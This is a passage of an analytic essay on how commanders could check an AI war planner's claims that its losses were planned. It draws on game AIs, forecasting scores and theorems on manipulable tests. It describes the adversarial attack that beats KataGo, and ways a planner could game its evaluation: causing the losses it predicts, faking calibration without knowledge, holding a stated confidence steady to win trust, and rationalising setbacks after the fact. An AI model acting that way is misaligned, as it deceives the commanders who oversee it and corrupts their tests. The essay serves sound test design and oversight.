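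People who played Ataraxos said it felt uncannily lucky, with the right pieces always in the right places and its gambles paying off. They also said it fought harder than humans when behind, stalling and pestering, and was good at turning bad positions into wins or draws. To an opponent, a planned sacrifice and a skilful recovery may look much alike. The AI's estimate of its winning chances could distinguish them, since in a recovery it should drop with the loss and rise only as the opponent makes mistakes.

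### Who was on the other side

DeepNash's results show how much a program's record depends on its opponents. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022, and DeepMind reported that it ranked among the site's all-time top three players. Sokota and colleagues point out that most serious players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to one. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed and that they could therefore reuse a trick that worked. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Niemeijer.

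The 84 per cent figure was accurate, but it was measured against a different group of opponents. A commander who reads that an AI planner's sacrifices worked in 84 per cent of exercises would want to know who played the enemy and whether they were trying to exploit the planner's weaknesses.

### The fleet that sank its own ships

An older program, Eurisko, helped the computer scientist Douglas Lenat win a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller by exploiting the rules. Players designed a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget and fought with it. Lenat designed his with the help of Eurisko, his own program, which searched for useful rules of thumb and tried them out. Most of his rivals built large warships. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a game publisher's forum, lists 96 ships in Lenat's fleet, 75 of them missile ships of a single heavily armoured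 class with little agility.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fast, unarmoured fleet. According to the usual account, the new rules rewarded a fleet's average agility, so his side destroyed its own damaged ships to keep the average up. The organisers asked him not to enter in 1983. *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post that tries to reconstruct the events, warns that the story is drifting into "legend and folklore". The human runner-up in 1981 also seems to have brought a swarm of small, heavily armoured ships, which suggests that the rules favoured such fleets whoever designed them.

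If the story about the damaged ships is true, sinking them was clearly an intended sacrifice. Lenat's side did it on purpose, for a stated gain, and got that gain. A log of the program's estimates would presumably have looked like the planned column in the chess example. But an admiral could learn very little from it, because a wreck in the tournament mattered mainly through its effect in a formula. Real navies do sometimes scuttle crippled ships that would slow the rest down, but they lose the ship for the remainder of the war and may lose sailors with it.

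Even a planned sacrifice can succeed because of how the game was designed, so anyone reading an exercise record has to ask why it worked. In the bridgehead example, they would need to find out whether the enemy reserve moved because a player wanted the river crossing or because the simulator sends reserves towards the nearest lost position.

### KataGo's confident defeats

Although Go has simple rules and KataGo plays it far better than any human, KataGo lost most of its games against a program that Wang and colleagues trained solely to beat it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent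 of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none, and the attacker captures all of it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

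KataGo's log during these defeats is the most useful part for judging sacrifices. For most of the game, its estimated chance of winning typically stood above 99 per cent. It then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Until then, an observer would have seen the estimate stay high while KataGo's position got worse. In the chess example, that pattern indicated a plan, but here it resulted from a blind spot in the program. The attacker's estimates changed slowly and were less confident.

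Replaying the game would not have helped much either, because the same network would have made the same misjudgement. More search reduced the attacker's win rate but did not remove the problem. Hill and Blair's proposal to cross-check independently built AI systems might well have failed too, because people have used the same attack to beat the Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Different teams built these programs, but they probably learned in much the same way, through self-play.

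Researchers have since tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained one won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.
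- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was to blame. A retrained attacker won 78 per cent of its games against it at 65,536 visits.

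The defences increased the resources an attack needed, but Tseng and colleagues concluded in an April 2025 conference paper that none of the three could withstand an adaptive attacker. Adam Gleave, one of the team, told Scientific American that the attackers were "still pretty weak" and that the researchers had beaten them fairly easily.

Go-playing AIs were easy to defend against one fixed attack, which affects how to interpret improvement in an exercise record. Suppose an AI planner loses a bridgehead for nothing in one exercise, its developer adds that case to the training, and the planner does well when the exercise runs again. The record now shows an improvement, but the evidence from Go suggests that it may cover little more than the enemy's exact plan from the first exercise.

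The attacker baited KataGo, one of the strongest players in the world, by placing stones for it to surround, and this worked in more than nine games out of ten. But the attacker had learned what works against KataGo, and the same bait would not have fooled a human beginner, so those results alone would overstate its skill at deception. An AI planner's record against a single simulated enemy, like the one in *IFPV*, could overstate its skill in the same way.

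### From simulated dogfights to real ones

Board games leave out the physical world, but the AlphaDogfight Trials simulated some of it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the trials in August 2020, and AI pilots fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters. Heron Systems beat seven other teams, including Lockheed Martin's, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims Flawless Victory Going Undefeated in Digital Dogfight* (2020). Its AI then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot 5–0. According to Verdict, the pilot said after losing the first four rounds that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working.

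The conditions favoured the AI. The aircraft could use only forward-facing guns, so the fights resembled those of the Second World War more than modern air combat. *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, a news report on the match, quotes a saying from DARPA's programme manager, "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." It also notes that a machine in a simulation has perfect information, while a real pilot has to keep finding an opponent who is trying to disappear.

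Breaking Defense described the AI's flying as extremely aggressive and credited it with "superhuman aiming ability". But the AI flew in a simulator, where turning into an opponent's guns risked one round in a series of five rather than a pilot's life. A plan that gives up an aircraft to win the next exchange would also seem to lose little there, and a 5–0 score wouldn't show how much more it would lose in real combat.

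Real flights followed on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for testing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says that the teams took less than a year to go from first installing AI agents in the aircraft to a close-range engagement with a human pilot. That engagement took place in 2023. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

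The 2023 flights are fairly good evidence that software can carry a flying skill from a simulator into the air, but they are not a repeat of the 5–0 result from 2020. Officials did not announce who won, and several teams had supplied agents, so the 2020 record cannot simply be credited to whatever flew in 2023. Nobody was shooting, and both sides wanted everyone to land safely. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, emphasised trust in the algorithms. The base's account describes dogfighting as a problem to solve so that testing AI in the air could begin, not as the end goal.

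Flying also gives quick feedback. If the aircraft responds differently from the simulator, the AI can correct for it within a fraction of a second. The bridgehead plan allows no such correction, because the enemy commander's decision becomes visible only after the garrison has gone.

### What a commander could still check

Most of the ways to check a sacrifice in a game are unavailable in war. Nobody can return to day 3 and see what happens if the garrison holds the bridgehead. The army can rerun the plan in a simulator, but that only tests it against a model of the war, whereas a chess program looks ahead using the same rules that decide the game.

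Chess also has only one payoff. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, a strategy game with a partly hidden map. The program was rewarded only for winning, so its training did not penalise it for the units it lost along the way. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A commander cannot treat the loss of a garrison that way. An AI planner's estimated chance of victory could stay at 60 per cent while its plan sacrificed a thousand lives unnecessarily. Reviewers could not tell this from a careful sacrifice by looking at the estimate, unless the planner had also recorded what the best plan without the loss would have achieved.

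The strongest human Generals.io player still won more than a quarter of the games, so it takes many results to judge even a superhuman program. Ataraxos completed 163 million games in training, while an army might run a few dozen large exercises with a planner before a war. A Stratego player can also find out afterwards which piece was the Marshal, but a general may never learn whether the enemy's reserve moved in response to the sacrifice or had orders to move anyway. An enemy who has seen a sacrifice used as bait can also respond differently the next time.

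Rationalisation is also harder to spot in war. In chess, the only new information is the opponent's move, so an unexplained jump in the estimate stands out. A headquarters receives reports all day, so if a planner's estimate recovers, the planner could nearly always attribute the change to a new report.

As in games, an AI planner in war could regularly record its estimated chance of success, because this needs only storage. Suppose it does so every few hours. On day 1 it estimates a 60 per cent chance of trapping the reserve by day 6, and expects to lose the bridgehead on the way. If the estimate is still 58 per cent when the bridgehead falls, that is some support for its claim to have intended the loss. If the estimate drops to 25 per cent when the bridgehead falls, then climbs back to 55 per cent by the next morning with no new sighting of the reserve, the commander has good reason to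 doubt the claim. She would have that reason on day 4, while her spare force is still uncommitted.

She should give the steady estimate less weight than the collapse. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99 per cent in games that it was about to lose. A language model may also choose a plan without using the percentage it states, and a developer who wanted commanders to trust the system could train it to keep that percentage steady.

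## How should predicted setbacks be recorded and scored?

An exercise record is a fair test of a planner only if the planner cannot revise its forecasts once play begins and nobody can remove embarrassing games from the record.

### What the planner files before play

Before each game, the planner files an entry for every setback that its plan accepts. For the bridgehead, the entry might look like this, with invented figures:

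| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setback | The enemy takes the bridgehead, at a cost of up to 400 of our troops |
| Date | Day 3, or a day either side |
| Chance of the setback | 80% |
| Payoff | The northern brigade cuts the road while most of the enemy reserve is between the road and the river |
| Deadline | End of day 6 |
| Chance of the payoff if the bridgehead falls | 90% |
| Chance of the payoff if we reinforce the bridgehead instead | 35% |
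| Sign that the plan has failed | At noon on day 4, the reserve has turned back or the brigade has not left its assembly area |

The expected benefit needs this much detail because an umpire could otherwise find "a stronger position in the north" in almost any result. The 35 per cent figure shows what the planner expects to gain from the loss. The sign of failure is set for day 4 because that is when the commander has to decide about her spare force.

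The 90 per cent forecast can be scored only if the bridgehead falls. Prediction markets have a similar problem with conditional questions and have to refund people's money if the condition isn't met, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Cancelling the forecast in the same way would let a planner that commands the garrison avoid a bad score. If the trap began to look doubtful on day 2, the planner could reinforce the bridgehead and hold it, and the 90 per cent forecast would go unscored. The organisers should therefore also score the combined forecast that the bridgehead falls and the trap works. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and it can be scored in every game.

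A third party, independent of the developer and the umpires, takes the file and computes its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the file. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different file that yields the same string. The third party publishes the string before play and keeps the file secret so that the opposing players can't read the plan. After the game it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the forecasts are the original ones. The file should contain some random text, because an opponent could otherwise hash thousands of likely forecasts until one matched.

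A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not that it was the only one submitted. A planner could submit one file in which the bridgehead falls and another in which it holds, then reveal whichever proved correct. The third party should accept only one file per game, for the plan the commander adopted.

The organisers list the games before anyone plays them, and every listed game counts, even if they abandon it. Umpires who have not seen the forecasts decide whether each setback and payoff happened. A claim that a loss was intended scores nothing if the planner first makes it after the loss. The third party should still log the claim, because it is evidence about the planner's candour. If a planner says it meant to suffer ten setbacks but its files contain only six of them, the commander has a reason to doubt its next claim, even if the planner recovered from all ten.

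### The Brier score

Most forecasting research uses a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the payoff arrived and 0 if it did not. Then square the gaps and average them:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true estimate. If a planner estimates a 78 per cent chance of a payoff, its expected score is about 0.172 if it reports that figure and about 0.186 if it reports 90 per cent to reassure the commander.

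Consider an invented record of 40 games with 39 setbacks. The planner predicted 27 of them in advance:

| | Setbacks | Paid off or recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Not predicted | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| All | 39 | 28 | 72% |

The planner had given each of the 27 predicted payoffs a 90 per cent chance, so its Brier score is

$$\frac{21\times(0.9-1)^2+6\times(0.9-0)^2}{27}=\frac{0.21+4.86}{27}\approx 0.188$$

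Someone with no insight into the individual plans could have said 72 per cent every time, which is the overall recovery rate. That would have scored

$$\frac{21\times(0.72-1)^2+6\times(0.72-0)^2}{27}\approx 0.176$$

So the planner did worse than a constant forecast of 72 per cent. Its forecasts implied about 24 payoffs out of 27, but only 21 occurred. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody could have known the 72 per cent figure until the games were over, but any constant from 66 to 89 per cent would have beaten the planner. The shortfall could be bad luck, since even if every payoff had a 90 per cent chance, six or more of the 27 would fail about one time in twenty.

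The example also shows why the score has to include every game. Leaving out four of the failed payoffs would give 21 out of 23, or 91 per cent, and make the planner's forecasts look almost perfect. Umpires' rulings could have the same effect even if no game were left out. Free adjudication changed about 15 per cent of outcomes between Epstein's two runs, and the same rate here would change about four of the 27 payoffs.

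A Brier score has two parts. Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Refinement measures how well the forecasts sort the cases into likely and unlikely. In the example, the calibration part is (0.90 − 0.78)², or about 0.015, and the refinement part is about 0.173. The constant forecast of 72 per cent has the same refinement, because the planner also gave every sacrifice the same probability.

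Suppose a better planner had forecast a 95 per cent chance of success for 18 of the sacrifices, of which 17 worked, and 45 per cent for the other nine, of which four did. The total is still 21 out of 27, but the Brier score falls to 0.117. The commander could use those forecasts to decide which sacrifices to accept, whereas a forecast of 90 per cent every time would not help her choose among them.

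The commander's decision can supply another score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) points out that every decision under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is what the decision-maker loses by acting on the forecast. Suppose the commander will keep her spare force for the brigade only if the trap has at least an 85 per cent chance of working, and will otherwise try to retake the bridgehead. If the planner forecasts 90 per cent whenever the true chance is 78 per cent, she will make the wrong choice every time. If her threshold were 60 per cent, the same exaggeration would not change her choice, so the penalty would be zero. The organisers should choose the scoring rule before play, because it can change which forecaster ranks higher, even when both are perfectly calibrated. The paper constructs two forecasters for which this happens.

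The planner's predicted setbacks turned out well 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for its unpredicted ones. The gap is in the hoped-for direction, but if prediction made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

### Losses that the planner can arrange

A planner that commands the garrison can easily predict that the bridgehead will fall, because it can make the prediction come true by leaving the troops short of ammunition or withdrawing them on day 3. In the example, the planner predicted 27 of 39 setbacks (69 per cent), but it could have caused all 27, so the figure alone is almost no evidence that it can forecast setbacks.

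*Test Design Under Falsification*, an economics paper by Skreta and Perez-Richet, studies tests in which the person being tested can pay to falsify the data or even alter the state of the world. A planner alters the state of the world when it makes a predicted loss come true through its own orders. Little deters it from doing this in a wargame, where no real soldiers die. The organisers can discourage it by subtracting each loss from the planner's result in the game, so that it gains nothing from throwing troops away to improve its forecasting record.

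Correctly predicting the gain from a sacrifice is much better evidence of foresight than correctly predicting the loss, because the enemy tries to prevent the gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner with real foresight correctly predicts the loss 95 per cent of the time and a planner without it 90 per cent of the time. A correct prediction of the loss then multiplies the odds that the planner has foresight by only 1.06. If the planner with foresight correctly predicts the trap that the loss is meant to set 75 per cent of the time, and the planner without it 25 per cent, a correct prediction of the trap multiplies those odds by three.

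A planner could still pick a payoff that the enemy has no reason to prevent. "We lose the bridgehead, and the brigade reaches the crossroads by day 6" is a safe forecast if the crossroads are behind our own lines. For each entry, someone should check before play that the enemy could stop the payoff and would want to. Some details of a predicted setback also deserve credit because the enemy chooses them, such as whether he attacks from the east with his heaviest tanks.

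### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes an easier test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. A planner with no knowledge of war can forecast 100 per cent whenever its past forecasts have been too low on average, and 0 per cent whenever they have been too high. The average error then moves back towards zero, whether or not the event occurs.

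Calibration is harder to fake because the tester checks each stated probability separately, but a forecaster can still fake it. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that, whatever sequence of events occurs, a forecaster can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies in the long run. To do this, it must choose its forecasts partly at random and see each result before making the next forecast. Whoever or whatever determines the events must not know the random choice in advance. Any forecaster that does not randomise will be miscalibrated on some sequence of events.

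Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version of the method. The forecaster may say only 25 or 75 per cent. It passes if the event happens at most half the time when it says 25, and at least half the time when it says 75. Suppose that over 20 games a planner has said 75 per cent ten times and seen four payoffs, and has said 25 per cent ten times and seen seven. Both figures are off. Write *d* for the shortfall at 75 per cent and *e* for the excess at 25 per cent, each weighted by how often the planner used that figure:

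$$d=(0.5-0.4)\times\tfrac{10}{20}=0.05,\qquad e=(0.7-0.5)\times\tfrac{10}{20}=0.10$$

The planner picks its next forecast at random, saying 25 per cent with probability *d*/(*d* + *e*), or one-third, and 75 per cent with probability two-thirds. If the next payoff arrives, it improves the record at 75 per cent or worsens the record at 25 per cent, depending on which figure the planner picked. If the payoff fails, the effects reverse. With these probabilities, the expected improvement and expected damage cancel out once each is weighted by the size of the existing error. The accumulated error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of games, and the average error shrinks towards zero, even though the planner uses no information about the enemy.

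An ignorant planner needs many games to be guaranteed a good calibration score, however. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, and in general no method can do better. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many games, and a record of 40 is too short for the guarantee to hold. Such a record is also too short to measure an honest planner's success rate very precisely, because a rate of 78 per cent over 27 payoffs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

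The method also fails if the planner can't see results between forecasts, so the organisers could collect its forecasts for ten games at once and release the results only after the tenth. The planner could still always quote the usual success rate, which is a far easier way to be calibrated without knowing anything about the particular plan.

The Brier score can distinguish between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100 per cent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one, and the other always gives 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, where lower is better. Foster and Hart recommend using the Brier score to identify expertise, since forecasters can always make their calibration error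 as small as they like.

Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the problem is much wider than calibration. Their theorem covers any test that meets three conditions:

- The test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true odds, whatever those odds are.
- The verdict depends only on what has happened so far and on the forecasts made along the way.
- The forecaster knows the test, or knows the odds with which the tester will choose between several tests.

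If a forecaster who knows the true odds has a 95 per cent chance of passing such a test, one who knows nothing can have a chance arbitrarily close to 95 per cent, whatever happens and however much data the tester collects.

The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the events. If the forecaster knew which odds Nature was using, it could announce them and pass 95 per cent of the time. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single random mixture of theories passes almost as often, whatever sequence Nature picks.

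An AI planner's long run of passes therefore does not by itself prove foresight if its developer knew the test. The theorem shows that a strategy for passing without foresight exists, but not that any planner uses one. A developer who trained a planner to score well on the organisers' test might unintentionally push it towards such a strategy, without the planner deliberately deceiving anyone.

An army can avoid the theorem's result by breaking one of its conditions. It could keep the test secret, although a developer who sees the results of several exercises may work it out. It could also set a pass mark, such as a Brier score of 0.15. That breaks the first condition, because a planner that correctly gives every payoff a 60 per cent chance would score 0.24 on average and fail. Rejecting such a planner may be acceptable, since few commanders would want to lose a garrison for a 60 per cent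 chance of a payoff. But a planner could also meet the pass mark by choosing only sacrifices whose results are easy to predict, so the organisers would have to set some of the problems themselves.

### Forecasts for battles nobody fought

Another solution is to require forecasts even for events that may never happen. The planner submits a full theory that gives the odds after every possible course of events, rather than one forecast per game. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test of this kind that rarely rejects the true theory and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing.

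Pomatto illustrates such a test with swans, and the same reasoning applies to payoffs. The tester picks a number *n* large enough that, under the planner's theory, there is less than a 5 per cent chance of *n* payoffs in a row and then a failure some day. The tester rejects the theory only if that happens, so a planner with the right theory will fail the test less than 5 per cent of the time. A planner that draws its theory at random from a list has no such protection, because the tester would reject every theory on the list after a run of payoffs longer than the largest *n* for any of them, followed by a failure.

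But such a run may be longer than any army could play. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in a companion paper, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), that an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection for any fixed number of periods under any test that accepts the true theory, whatever it is. Even a complete theory does not solve the problem if the army has only 40 games and rules out no theory in advance.

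Organisers of a software wargame can go back and play the other branch, an option these theorems leave out. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what would have happened. For the bridgehead, the organisers could save the game on day 2, then play it 50 times with the weak garrison and 50 times with reinforcements to check both the 90 per cent and the 35 per cent forecasts.

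Replays also show whether a loss caused what followed it. Suppose the enemy reserve nearly always ends up in the trap when the bridgehead falls. The loss may have drawn it there, or the enemy may have decided on day 1 to send everything to the river, which would explain both the fall of the bridgehead and the position of the reserve. A conditional forecast can be right in either case, but the sacrifice was worth making only if the loss drew the reserve in. If the reserve goes to the river just as often in replays with a strong garrison, losing the bridgehead gained the army nothing.

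AI planners may do worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI systems on both kinds, and they did significantly worse on the conditional ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Until its results appear, organisers should score a planner's forecasts for unplayed branches separately from the rest. Organisers also cannot replay a game with human opponents in the same way, because the players will remember what happened last time.

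### Two planners, one battle

A tester can also compare forecasters with each other. Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) proposes checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts they give. Suppose planner A gives each of 20 sacrifices a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, planner B gives each a 60 per cent chance, and 12 succeed. The results fit B's forecasts better. A might still have looked well calibrated over its whole record, because sacrifices on which the planners agreed could have hidden the error.

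Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true odds will pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If such a forecaster takes part, one who does not know the odds will fail, except in a set of cases that is small in a technical, topological sense but not necessarily improbable. The test also depends on forecasters disagreeing. Two planners built on the same language model may give the same wrong forecasts, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Developing the planners separately may not be enough to prevent this, since the same attack beat Go programs from several different teams.

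The best rival forecaster for testing sacrifices reads the planner's file but commands no troops. It could be another AI system or a group of staff officers. The rival cannot make the bridgehead fall, so its forecasts depend only on what it can foresee. If it predicts the losses as well as the planner does, the planner deserves no special credit for predicting them. If it gives the trap a 50 per cent chance and the planner gives it 90, the next few days of play will help to settle the disagreement.

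Public forecasting contests already compare rivals on the same questions, and AI systems did well in them in 2026:

- In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.
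- In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, AI agents had held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).
- In a separate contest over the summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the gap in the second quarter of 2025 as about 20 points.

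Given these results, a general lack of forecasting skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle for AI planners. But the contestants were mostly forecasting events they could not influence, and no opponent was trying to make their forecasts fail. In Wilson's figures, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an army choosing rivals would learn more from a few good ones than from many mediocre ones.

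### Starting from what the army already believes

The manipulation theorems assume that the tester has no idea how often the event happens. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, argues that this assumption largely explains their pessimistic conclusions. In a small example, an expert who knows the true chance of rain passes a test by being on the right side of 50 per cent. In the worst case, the true chance is exactly 50 per cent, and the expert passes half the time, as often as someone guessing. But if the tester thinks every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the expert should pass three times in four, and the guesser still only half the time. The result is then evidence of which one the forecaster is. If the tester initially thought the two equally likely, a wrong forecast should raise the probability of a guesser to about 67 per cent.

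An army also has beliefs about how often a sacrifice works, drawn from its own games and from history. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, turns such beliefs into a test. The tester makes her own forecasts and updates them as results come in. The expert passes if the expert's forecasts gave the actual results a higher probability than hers did, and if the two sets of forecasts keep differing by enough. If the tester's beliefs about the possible odds are sound, an ignorant forecaster has practically no chance of passing in the long run. A real expert can fail if the tester quickly learns the true odds, but then she has little need of an expert.

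The requirement to keep differing matters because it is easy to beat someone's forecasts by a tiny margin. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes how an ignorant planner could do it. Forty games have 2<sup>40</sup> possible sequences of success and failure, or about a trillion. The planner copies the army's forecasts but rules out one sequence, chosen at random, and spreads its probability over all the others. The planner then gives every other sequence a slightly higher probability than the army does, so it passes unless the sequence it ruled out occurs. An army should therefore decide before play how large a margin to require.

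In the 40-game example, let the army's forecast be a constant 72 per cent. The comparison for the 27 predicted payoffs is

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.72}\right)^{21}\times\left(\frac{0.10}{0.28}\right)^{6}\approx 0.22$$

The actual results were less than a quarter as likely under the planner's forecasts as under the constant, so the planner fails. If it had forecast 78 per cent every time, almost exactly the true rate, the results would have been only about 1.3 times as likely under its forecasts as under the constant. To beat the constant by a useful margin, a planner has to distinguish the sacrifices that will work from those that will not. The better planner described earlier, which forecast 95 and 45 per cent, would have done so.

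Beating the army's forecasts still doesn't show where the planner's knowledge came from. Silva's paper is mainly about fake experts who give good advice. The oracle of Delphi inspired it, because some historians think the oracle's priests were well informed by the many influential people who consulted them. Officers at a headquarters likewise send the planner their estimates, and it may forecast well by repeating what the best of them already believe. Its advice would still be useful, but the commander would be wrong to trust the planner over those officers when they disagree. The organisers could test for this by running some of the games without the officers' estimates and scoring those games separately.

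## How much should a good exercise record count in war?

Suppose an AI planner has passed every check described so far. In each of 60 games, it filed a forecast beforehand, deliberately sacrificed something, and got the benefit it predicted. A real planner is unlikely to have such a good record, so this case helps work out the most that an exercise record could be worth to the commander on day 4.

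### Sixty games without a failure

A perfect record doesn't mean that the planner never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the games are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the next), its chance of 60 successes is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself 60 times. A planner that fails one time in a hundred would have a perfect record more than half the time. The usual way to set a limit is to find the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

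$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

This figure, 4.9 per cent, is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small trials in people of treatments developed in animals. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small trial came to harm. Drug-safety staff use a shortcut, the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. It divides three by the number of patients, which gives 5 per cent for 60 games.

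Most commanders would accept a planner whose sacrifices fail less than one time in twenty. The calculation of that rate assumes that the games are independent and that the war will present the same kinds of situations as the games.

### Games that share a simulator

If all 60 games use the same simulator and the same stand-in enemy, one quirk can decide them all. For example, if the simulator always sends reserves towards the nearest lost position, the planner's bait will work every time, and the 60 successes will provide little more evidence than one.

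Education researchers have a similar problem with students from the same seminar group, who tend to resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. It depends on the group size *m* and the correlation *ρ* within a group, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information. For 60 games in one group with a correlation of 0.2, that is

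$$\frac{60}{1+\rho(m-1)}=\frac{60}{1+0.2\times 59}=\frac{60}{12.8}\approx 4.7$$

So the 60 games count as only about five independent ones. Putting 4.7 into the earlier formula raises the bound on the failure rate from 4.9 to about 47 per cent. More games of the same kind would barely lower it, because 600 of them would count as 4.97 and no number would count as more than five. Varying the games would help much more. If the army split the 60 games into six groups of ten, each with its own simulator and enemy, and the groups were independent, the games would count as 21 and the bound would be about 13 per cent.

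Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, although the range is wide. Applying 0.2 to wargames is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients at a medical practice are identical and measuring more than one of them is pointless. A software planner that plays the same software enemy from nearly the same starting position may come close to that. The army can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because it can't tell whether results cluster unless some of them differ.

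Engineers who test safety software also worry about this. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model tests in which one result can make the same result more likely on the next test. In the extreme case, every later test repeats the first result. A planner that fails 30 per cent of the time would then have a 70 per cent chance of a perfect record, whether it played 60 games or 6,000.

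Their worked example uses the target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, set for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor in the example thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, and always assumes the worst case that fits her beliefs. As successes accumulate, her confidence rises and then falls towards zero. In independent tests, even a small failure rate would eventually produce a failure, so a very long run without one starts to look like a sign that the tests are too easy or that someone is missing the failures. The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, and no commander could hope for one failure in 10,000. Still, an army whose planner has won 60 games in a row would learn more by making the games harder than by playing another 60 at the same difficulty.

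### Counting an exercise as a fraction of a battle

Medical statisticians often want to use results from an old trial in a new one where the patients or the treatment differ slightly. One standard tool for this is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. A prior is what an analyst believes before seeing new data. To build a power prior, the analyst takes the likelihood of the old results (the chance of getting them at each possible failure rate) and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. The old results count in full at a power of 1 and not at all at 0.

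If the analyst decides that an exercise is worth a tenth of a real case, the power is 0.1. The likelihood of the perfect record becomes

$$\left[(1-p)^{60}\right]^{0.1}=(1-p)^{6}$$

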